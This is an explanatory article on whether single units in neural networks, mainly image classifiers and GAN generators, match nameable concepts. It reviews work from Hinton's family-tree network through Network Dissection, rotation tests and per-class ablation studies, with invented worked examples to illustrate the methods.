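# Interpretable units found in vision and language networks before 2020

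## What was meant by calling a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the thousands or billions of numbers used in the calculations. Critics have therefore long called neural networks black boxes, meaning that they give answers without anyone being able to say how. Over the same years, and especially in the decade before 2020, researchers found single parts in trained networks that respond to things people have words for, such as lamps, curves, quotation marks and the sentiment of a product review.

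These two observations seem to conflict. How much they do depends on which complaint people were making when they called a network a "black box", and on how much we can conclude from finding one part we can name.

### Units, weights and activations

The smallest part of interest is the unit. A unit receives numbers from units in the layer below, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wrote this as two equations:

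x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

Here y_i is the output of unit i in the layer below, w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j, and x_j is the total input to unit j. The second equation maps that total to a value between 0 and 1, y_j, which is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends. Many later networks use a simpler function, the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most also add a constant, called the bias, to the total.

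Training starts from random weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the standard procedure, which compares the network's output with the desired output and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Nobody assigns a job to the "hidden" units between input and output, which Hinton described in Scientific American (1992) as "free to construct their own representations of the input." *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) traces the opacity of these systems to this freedom, arguing that machine learning developers have little influence over how their systems solve a problem, which is also why the systems find solutions that nobody would have thought of.

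A convolutional image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and scores each label in a fixed list, such as "dog" or "lamp". Its layers consist of small detectors, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the picture. One detector's outputs across all positions form a channel, which researchers usually treat as one unit. A recurrent network processes text one character or word at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next, so earlier text can affect the next prediction. In the common designs these numbers sit in memory cells, and each cell counts as a unit. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that stands for one word. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts.

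*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as a running sum. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. Attention modules move information between positions, multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at each position, and both add their results to the list. A "neuron" in a transformer generally means a hidden unit in one of the perceptrons.

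### One unit or many

The simplest way for a network to represent dogs is to have one unit that is on for dogs and off for everything else. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. They argued instead for distributed representations, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many things.

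Their case rested on efficiency. Suppose a hundred units record where a dot lies in a square. A local scheme divides the square into a ten-by-ten grid and gives one unit to each cell, so a dot moving from one side to the other passes through ten distinguishable positions. The alternative gives each unit a large circle, with a radius a quarter of the square's width, and scatters the circles so that they overlap. A dot crossing the middle of the square then enters or leaves a circle about eighty times, and each time the set of active units changes. Together the units locate the dot about eight times as finely, although each unit alone locates it much less precisely. In general, for a feature with k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r the radius. Doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space multiplies accuracy by 32. The scheme works best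 for features that are rare at any given moment, because when many dots are present at once it becomes unclear which active units belong to which dot.

There is a good reason for a network to spread a concept across many units, and a person who inspects only one of them will see a vague blob. Hinton and colleagues granted that a single unit is easier to name, since it acts as a "handle". They also warned that the feeling of understanding can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting units.

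In his paper on learned representations, Hinton described a small network in which some of the hidden units could be interpreted. He drew two family trees with the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians, and turned them into 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. Each person had one input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as English or as young. The 24 person inputs fed a layer of only six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton could interpret several of the six from their weights. One mainly separated English from Italian. Another coded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level, and a third coded the branch of the family. None coded sex, which was unnecessary because each relationship word (aunt, nephew) already fixes the sex of the answer. The network got all four of the held-back facts right in one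 run and three in another. This was a small test, but direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have pointed to the wrong answers.

This network represents Colin as a pattern of activity over six units, with no unit of his own. Some of those units, however, represent recognizable features, such as generation and nationality, that nobody had put into the data. A distributed representation of people can thus consist of local representations of their features, and whether a concept has its own unit depends on the concept. The example was also unusually easy to interpret. Only one person input was on at a time, so the weight from Colin's input determined how each hidden unit would respond to him. In a deep network, many layers of calculation separate the input from the unit.

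A direction is intermediate between a single unit and a whole pattern. It assigns a number to each unit in a layer, and multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives one quantity. A single unit is the special case with 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. Barez and colleagues give the usual reason for giving single units more attention than other directions, which is that where a function such as the ReLU acts on each unit separately, the computation itself distinguishes the individual units. In the residual stream of a transformer, no operation picks them out, and a concept may lie along any direction.

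### Three complaints in one phrase

The phrase "black box" predates the worry about neural networks. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the philosopher Mario Bunge's 1963 definition of a black box as "a fiction" that stands for systems which stimuli enter and reactions leave. In this sense, a black box is a way of describing something, and one can describe even a well-understood clock that way. Applied to neural networks, the phrase came to express three complaints that writers often fail to distinguish.

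One meaning of "black box" is a model whose workings are kept secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines black boxes as "systems that hide their internal logic to the user." One of its examples is COMPAS, a score for an offender's risk of reoffending, which its maker kept as a trade secret. A secret model can still be simple. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), drawing on a 2019 paper by Rudin, gives the example of a recidivism score used by courts that is closed to outsiders, but whose documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand.

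Another complaint is that the logic is visible but too complicated to follow. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for humans to understand. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, said this complexity was partly why their field neglected neural networks. A single weight is easy to understand, they wrote, but a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands. The effect of one input can also depend on the values of the others, so nobody can work it out in isolation.

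The remaining complaint is that the network has no parts a person could name. Craven and Shavlik listed this as a separate problem: hidden units often match no well-understood feature of the problem, because meaningful features are spread over many units and each unit plays a part in many features. In the mid-1990s paper *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun wrote that such units "typically do not represent clear, logical entities." His network, which calculated the position of a robot arm, had only five hidden units, yet he judged a unit-by-unit translation into rules to be difficult, so he extracted rules from the behaviour of the network as a whole. Eleven of these rules, on average, covered half of the arm's possible positions, and ten thousand covered 84.4%. He suspected that "neural networks are their own best description" and that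 some have no compact translation into rules.

An interpretable unit has no bearing on secrecy, since a company can know exactly which unit responds to dogs and tell no one. A single such unit also does little to reduce complexity, because a person who understands one part in ten thousand still cannot follow the calculation. Many named units, with a readable account of how they connect, would help much more. An interpretable unit does directly contradict the claim that a network's parts have no nameable meaning. But one example does not settle the matter, because Thrun qualified the claim with "typically" and Craven and Shavlik with "often". Someone has to establish how common such units are and whether they affect the network's output.

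### Four tests for a dog unit

In a hypothetical example, a researcher notices that one of the 512 units in a layer of an image classifier seems to activate for dogs. Four tests are relevant to this finding. The figures below are invented.

She first checks how well the unit's activity matches the concept. She runs 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show a dog, through the network and looks at the hundred that activate the unit most. Ninety show dogs, but that is fewer than a fifth of the dogs in the set. If she lowers the threshold until 400 of the 500 dog photographs exceed it, so do 300 other pictures, of wolves, foxes and shaggy rugs, and only 57% of the photographs above the threshold show a dog. Calling it a "dog unit" is therefore a claim about a particular threshold, and the unit qualifies as a concept detector if she states that threshold, as she should. She should also check whether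 the unit is responding to things that often appear with dogs, such as lawns. Guidotti and colleagues retell the case of a classifier for wolves and huskies that labeled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the picture.

A researcher can test the complaint that a network's parts have no nameable meaning by counting the units that match a labelled concept. With 512 units in a layer and, say, 1,000 concepts, there are 512,000 possible pairings, and some will match by luck. If only one unit in the layer matches anything, the complaint holds with one exception. If 300 match, the complaint is much weaker, at least for that layer. The count needs care because several units may match dogs, and one unit may match both dogs and violins. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

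Neither result shows that the network uses the unit. A researcher can test this by ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation so that it no longer varies with the picture, then measuring what the network loses. She can set the activation to zero, though that may put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, or to its average, which keeps the usual level and removes only the information. If the network then misses many more dogs but does as well as before on everything else, it was relying on the unit for dogs. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because another unit may be doing the same job. Hinton noticed that when training penalizes squared weights, two units sometimes develop nearly the same weights at half strength, which halves the penalty: (0.5w)² + (0.5w)² = 0.5w². If one of the pair is ablated, the other still works. Barez and colleagues include reliance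 in their definition of what a neuron represents. For them a neuron represents "blue" if it is active for the word, close to zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it.

Finally she tries to read the computation from the weights. Suppose five units in the layer below have already been named snout, floppy ear, fur, grass and hoof, and each is either on (1) or off (0). Their weights, taken from a worked example in Craven and Shavlik, are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, with a bias of −9, and the dog unit comes on if the total exceeds zero. A snout and an ear give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the unit is on. An ear and fur without a snout give −1, so it is off. Adding a hoof to the snout and ear lowers the total to −3. The unit comes on only when at least one of three rules is met: snout, ear and fur together; snout and ear without a hoof; or snout and fur without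 a hoof. Grass has a weight of zero, which rules out the suspicion that the unit responds to lawns, provided the units called "snout" and "fur" detect what their names describe.

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that carries out a describable computation like this one. This circuit was easy to read because it had only five inputs. For n on-or-off inputs there are 3^n possible rules of this kind, which makes 243 for five inputs. For 512 inputs, the number has 245 digits. Thrun observed that translating units into rules one by one is easier when each unit has few connections. The same is true of reading weights, which is hopeless unless most of them are near zero.

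## Do single units in image classifiers match things people can name?

Between 2011 and 2014, three groups collected the pictures that most activated single units in networks far larger than Hinton's family-tree network. Each group reported units that matched recognizable things. Their evidence varies a good deal in strength, mostly because they chose units differently and only one group counted the failures.

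### The first reports

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a close variant of AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. For each of a random subset of channels in layers two to five, they found the nine strongest activations across a separate set of photographs. To see which part of a photograph caused an activation, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse until they reached the pixels. Some of these operations discard information. Pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood, so they recorded where each largest value had been and put it back there.

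The nine results for one channel tended to look alike. Layer two responded to corners and to edges combined with colors, and layer three to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer four had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer five had channels for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The nine photographs for one layer-five channel seemed to have little in common, but the reverse projection showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects. Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a gray square over a photograph. The channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. They showed a random subset of channels, which guards against displaying only the best cases, but they judged the resemblances by eye and did not count the channels that matched nothing.

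The most famous unit of these years, the "cat neuron", came from a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain contains cells specific to a single kind of thing, and Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn similarly specific detectors from unlabeled images.

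"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of them faces, trying 20 thresholds per unit and keeping the most accurate. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, while answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. The same procedure with cat faces and human bodies gave best units at about 75% and 77%.

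Choosing the best of many units on the same pictures used to score it inflates the result. When Le and colleagues applied the same selection to the network before training, the best face unit reached 67.0% and the best cat unit 66.0%, so selection alone accounts for only a point or two. The best of 100,000 simple filters, patches cut from the training frames and compared directly with each picture, reached 74.0% for faces and about 67% for cats. When Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a standard program found a face and trained the network again, the best face unit fell to 72.5%, so training on faces had evidently produced the face detector. The cat neuron was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, and a search for the single best unit cannot show how common such units are.

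### Object detectors in a scene classifier

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) counted the units that matched things people can name. They trained a network with the AlexNet design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels named only places, so any unit that detected lamps would have developed without labels for lamps.

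Zhou and colleagues ran 200,000 pictures through the network and found those that activated each unit most. To find which part of a picture activated the unit, they covered a patch 11 pixels wide at about 5,000 positions and recorded how the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, this region averaged 72 pixels across, although the network's connections allowed up to 195. They then cropped the top 60 pictures for each unit to the relevant region and showed them to paid workers online. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and said whether the theme was a color, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. To catch careless answers, the researchers included three pictures that did not belong.

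For about 60% of the units in each layer, at least 75% of the pictures fitted the unit's theme. In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, and each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp. An identical network trained on ImageNet had 15 units that detected dogs.

The objects that had their own units were mostly those useful for identifying scenes. Zhou and colleagues worked out which object best identifies each kind of scene, then counted how many kinds of scene each object best identified. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units for each object, compared with 0.54 for how often the object appeared in the pictures.

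When a worker names a theme after seeing sixty pictures and then reports how many of the same sixty fit it, the theme is tested only on the pictures that suggested it. For a unit labeled "lamp", the resulting percentage also leaves out any lamps that failed to activate it. And every new network would need a new round of human labeling.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) largely solved these problems by fixing the vocabulary in advance and scoring every unit against every word in it. Its dataset, Broden, merges five existing collections in which people had outlined things in photographs, and covers 1,197 concepts across objects, object parts, materials, textures, scenes and colors. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so one pixel can be labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Texture and scene labels cover a whole picture, and a program assigned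 one of eleven color names to each pixel.

The procedure for one unit, k, and one concept, c, goes as follows. Bau and colleagues run every Broden picture x through the network and collect the unit's activation at every position. They find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. A deep layer produces a coarse grid of activations, 13 by 13 in the case of AlexNet's fifth layer, so they scale the grid up to the size of the picture by interpolating between neighboring values. The pixels at or above T_k form the unit's mask, M_k(x). The pixels that people labeled with the concept form a second mask, L_c(x). The score is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over the dataset:

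IoU(k,c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over pictures that have at least one label of the same category as c. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that exceeds the threshold for several concepts is named after the highest-scoring one.

As an invented example, suppose the dataset has 1,000 pictures of 10,000 pixels each, and lamps cover 40,000 of those ten million pixels. The unit's highlighted pixels are the top 0.5%, or 50,000. If 12,000 pixels are in both masks, the union is 50,000 + 40,000 − 12,000 = 78,000, and the score is 12,000 / 78,000, or about 0.15. This is well above the cutoff for a lamp detector, although fewer than a quarter of the unit's highlighted pixels lie on a lamp.

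IoU penalizes a label for being too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a 2025 paper, illustrates this with a unit that activates only for dogs and cats. "Pet" is the only label that gets a perfect IoU. Precision and recall each measure one kind of error, so a wrong label can still get a perfect score on one of them.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment, using AlexNet trained on the 205 kinds of place. They began with the units whose human-written descriptions raters had confirmed. For each unit, other raters saw 15 pictures with its most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them. These raters did not know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase.

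| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At the last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted some description for three quarters of the units. They accepted the program's label for 71% of those, or a little over half of the layer. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports that raters accepted the program's label for 75% of conv5's object units. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the program's labels, compared with 96% of human labels. Bau and colleagues blamed Broden's small vocabulary of colors and textures for the poor results in the early layers.

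### What the counts depended on

To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit in a layer. In AlexNet, colors and textures dominated the first two layers, and object and part detectors were most common in the fifth. This agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus had seen by eye.

Among the designs they tested, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks generally had more. But layers with more units tend to have higher counts, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in the journal version, and VGG came first when they divided the count by the number of units. Widening AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors with about the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

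The number and kind of detectors depended heavily on the training task. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognize objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture in order, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to color in black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors, which makes sense because it never received color as an input. These results make the cat neuron look less typical, although Le and colleagues used a very different network and a test that was easier to pass.

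Some units also came to match a different concept when the task changed. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and continued training it on scenes. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, while 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their original concept.

More accurate networks were not always more interpretable. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to mix the units together.

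### Would any direction do as well?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) claimed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the pictures that most activate a single unit are no more alike than those that most activate an arbitrary mixture of units. If so, finding lamps in a unit's top pictures means little. They collected the pictures with the highest activation for each unit and for random directions in the layer, which are mixtures of its units. With handwritten digits, one unit's top pictures shared a diagonal stroke, and one random direction's shared a loop at the lower left. The results looked similar for photographs run through AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in single units.

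If they were right, naming units would be a mistake even when the names fit. Bau and colleagues tested the claim on AlexNet's fifth layer, which produces 256 numbers at each position. They treated these numbers as a vector f(x) and multiplied it by a random 256-by-256 rotation matrix Q, so each entry of the new vector Qf(x) is a mixture of all the old units.

A case with two units shows the idea. Let a be the activation of a lamp unit and b that of a bed unit, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

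r₁ = (a + b) / √2

r₂ = (a − b) / √2

A picture of a lamp, with a = 10 and b = 0, gives r₁ = 7.1, and so does a picture of a bed, with a = 0 and b = 10. The value of the new unit r₁ alone therefore does not distinguish a lamp from a bed. The rotation loses no information, however, because a = (r₁ + r₂) / √2. The same holds for 256 units. If g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), since Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so the rotated network gives the same outputs as the original.

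The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, whereas it should have matched about as many concepts as before if all directions were equally interpretable. The count fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on scenes and on one trained on objects, and the count dropped in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network on rotated activations. It reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% for the same retraining without the rotation, so a network can learn almost as well from rotated activations.

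The conflict with Szegedy and colleagues comes largely from a difference in measurement. In the journal version, the top pictures for one mixture of units look like a consistent set of heads, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single head unit. A few top pictures can therefore look convincing for a direction that matches poorly overall. Szegedy and colleagues judged only such pictures, by eye, and noted that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. The rotation test is much better evidence, and it shows that training aligns many concepts with single units, at least in the fifth layer of AlexNet.

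Finding nameable units does not show that single units are the best place to look for concepts. Bau and colleagues compared units with random directions, and a direction chosen to fit a concept could do better than either. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for combinations of channels that code concepts. They found that most concepts took several channels to code, that a channel often helped to code several concepts, and that combinations captured the meaning of a representation better than single channels did. These findings fit Hinton's picture of concepts spread over units, some of which can still be named.

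### How much a match is worth

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben objects that Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues never justify it. He adds that even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 30%.

The threshold is low. In the invented lamp example, a unit would pass with 3,462 shared pixels, so 93% of its highlighted area could lie outside the lamps. That is still far better than chance, since a mask of the same size scattered at random would share about 200 pixels with the lamps and score 0.002. Bau and colleagues defended the threshold on the grounds that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a particular unit with a score of 0.05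 matches its label.

On the other hand, an IoU makes a match look worse than it is. Two regions of equal size that share 46% of their area have an IoU of 0.30. A 13-by-13 grid cannot trace the outline of a lamp, so even a perfect lamp unit would score lower because of errors at the edges. The fixed size of the mask also limits the score. If walls covered 1.5 million of the ten million pixels, a unit whose 50,000 highlighted pixels all lay on walls would score 0.033 and fail.

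*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later study by the same group, tested how well a unit with a low score can detect its concept. The study used a VGG network trained on scenes, this time with the top 1% of activations and a segmentation program in place of human outlines. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. Its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a collection the network had not trained on, with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. So a unit can detect airplanes fairly well even if it outlines them poorly. But this is only one unit, and its score is more than twice the threshold. The objection still applies to units that barely pass, and a count of detectors includes those along with the good ones.

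Freiesleben also points out that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, even in ResNet, while as many as 37 ResNet units match "airplane". The missing concepts weaken the idea that a network stores each human concept in its own unit. They matter less for the complaint that a network's parts have no nameable meaning, which concerns how many units match no concept. Some concepts may be absent because the task did not need them, as with the colors in the coloring network, and others may be spread over several units, as Fong and Vedaldi found. A unit can also count as uninterpretable only because Broden has no label for what it detects, and Zhou and colleagues gave the example of a unit for the corner of a room.

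The 37 airplane units are harder to interpret. They may each detect something different, as the six lamp units did, or they may largely duplicate one another. Either way, no single unit is the network's whole representation of airplanes.

The 0.5% cut-off is a less obvious weakness, because it means the label describes only the unit's highest activations. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it, units' labels became more general. A unit for horses and a unit for paintings were both relabeled as detectors of the color brown. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) tried to describe more of a unit's behavior by allowing labels that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", which also works for polysemantic units. But these labels still covered only the top activations, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), and the search was not guaranteed to find the best label,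 according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). A "lamp unit" is therefore a unit that tends to pick out lamps when it is most active, and its moderate activations may mean something else.

Freiesleben's last objection is that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. Like Barez and colleagues, he holds that a unit represents a concept only if the network also relies on it, and Network Dissection measures only activation. Zeiler and Fergus had already found cases where the strongest activation was not for the feature the classifier relied on most. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in layer five responded to the writing on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Ablation is needed to find out whether a classifier uses its airplane units, and Bau, Zhu and colleagues later did this.

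## Do image classifiers rely on the units people can name?

Network Dissection does not show whether a classifier would do any worse without its lamp unit. In 2018, two groups tested this by ablating units and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because one group measured accuracy over all classes and the other measured accuracy on one class at a time.

### A challenge to selective units

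Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They ablated units by setting them to zero, which did less damage than setting them to their average activation, at least in the CIFAR-10 networks.

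Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some networks generalize, meaning that they do well on pictures they weren't trained on, while others memorize. A network that memorizes the label of every picture should need more of its capacity than one that has found a pattern, so losing units should hurt it more. To force networks to memorize, the researchers shuffled some of the training labels. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed units in random order. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same layout and correct labels, the five that generalized best also withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalized worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, those that withstood removal better tended to be more accurate on new pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.914, where 1 would mean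 identical rankings.

They then asked whether the units that favor one class are the important ones. Their selectivity index for a unit is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for horses and 0.1 for everything else has an index of 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

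Selective units were no more important than other units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, although nearly all of this came from the early layers and there was no relationship in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units also did no more damage than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that methods which study such units "may be misleading". They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels, and that their results might not carry over to such features.

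### One class at a time

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialized unit's effect. Suppose a classifier has 365 classes, with equally many test pictures of each, and removing one unit lowers accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points without changing accuracy on any other class. Overall accuracy then falls by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured how much removing a single unit lowered accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, trained on ImageNet or on 365 kinds of place. One unit in the fifth layer of the places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls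 by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. No single unit's removal changed overall accuracy by as much as one point, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. Yet for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Those last figures take the worst of 365 classes for each unit, and with 200 test pictures per class, the worst drop will usually be above zero by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activations at random, as in Network Dissection, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. Chance could inflate the worst drop just as much for random directions, but removing them did less damage to the worst class than removing units did. The difference in overall accuracy between removing units and removing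 random directions was tiny.

Removing a more selective unit did more damage to the worst-hit class and less to overall accuracy. A unit's best IoU with a Broden concept also predicted the damage to its worst-hit class, though less strongly, probably because a bed unit is useful for several kinds of room. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict, from a unit's IoU scores, which class its removal would damage most. Trained on three AlexNets, the model was right for 38.7% of the units in two others, compared with a 1 in 365 chance for a random guess. A unit's match with human concepts therefore partly predicts what the network uses it for. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture in a separate experiment, where some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some for none.

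### Removing sets of units

If several units do the same job, removing only one understates how much the network relies on the group. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time picking the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units had a negligible effect.

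In 2020 Bau and colleagues ran a larger version on the VGG scene classifier that contained the airplane unit. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal hurt a given class on the training pictures, then removed sets of them and measured the effect on new pictures. Their score for a class is a two-way test between that class and all other scenes, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them lowered the score from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger sets gave these results:

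| Units removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network hardly ever labels another scene a ski resort, a two-way score of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. So 20 of the 512 units account for nearly all of its ability to recognize this class. In the third row, the network was almost useless as a classifier, so the result shows only that the 20 remaining units carry enough information to separate ski resorts from a mixture of other scenes. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its two-way score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

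Bau and colleagues chose these sets by how much removing the units reduced accuracy, not by the units' labels, so some of the 20 units may match nothing a person can name. But they found that units important to many classes tended to match concepts better than units important to one class or none.

They also found supporting evidence without ablating anything. An adversarial attack changes a picture in ways that people cannot see but that cause a classifier to mislabel it. When an attack made the classifier label a ski resort as a "bedroom", the activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were no such things. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one.

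### Switching objects on and off

A more direct test of a label is to choose units that match trees, alter them, and see whether trees are what changes. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) did this with the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator turns random numbers into a picture, while a second network learns to tell its pictures from real ones. A "tree unit" in the generator is active where a tree is about to appear. Bau and colleagues labeled units much as Network Dissection did, but compared them with the objects that a segmentation program found in the finished picture. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34.

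To measure what a set of units U does to an object c, they compared pictures with the set forced on and forced off:

δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here x_i is the picture with the units set to a level typical of places where c appears, x_a is the picture with the units set to zero, s_c marks the pixels showing c, and E is the average over pictures and positions. If trees covered 30% of the pixels with the units on and 10% with them off, δ would be 0.2. Bau and colleagues also divided by the object's usual share of the picture to compare rare objects with common ones.

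Most objects depended on several units, but 512 units can form more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20, too many to test. The researchers instead gave each unit a setting between 0 (left alone) and 1 (fully forced on or off). They adjusted all the settings together to maximize δ, with a penalty on large settings, and kept the 20 units with the highest settings.

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suspected the generator had learned that conference rooms always have chairs and bedrooms always have windows. The 2020 study used a simpler rule for a generator of churches, choosing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Removing them cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3%,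 left the buildings in place, and revealed walls and windows where the trees had been.

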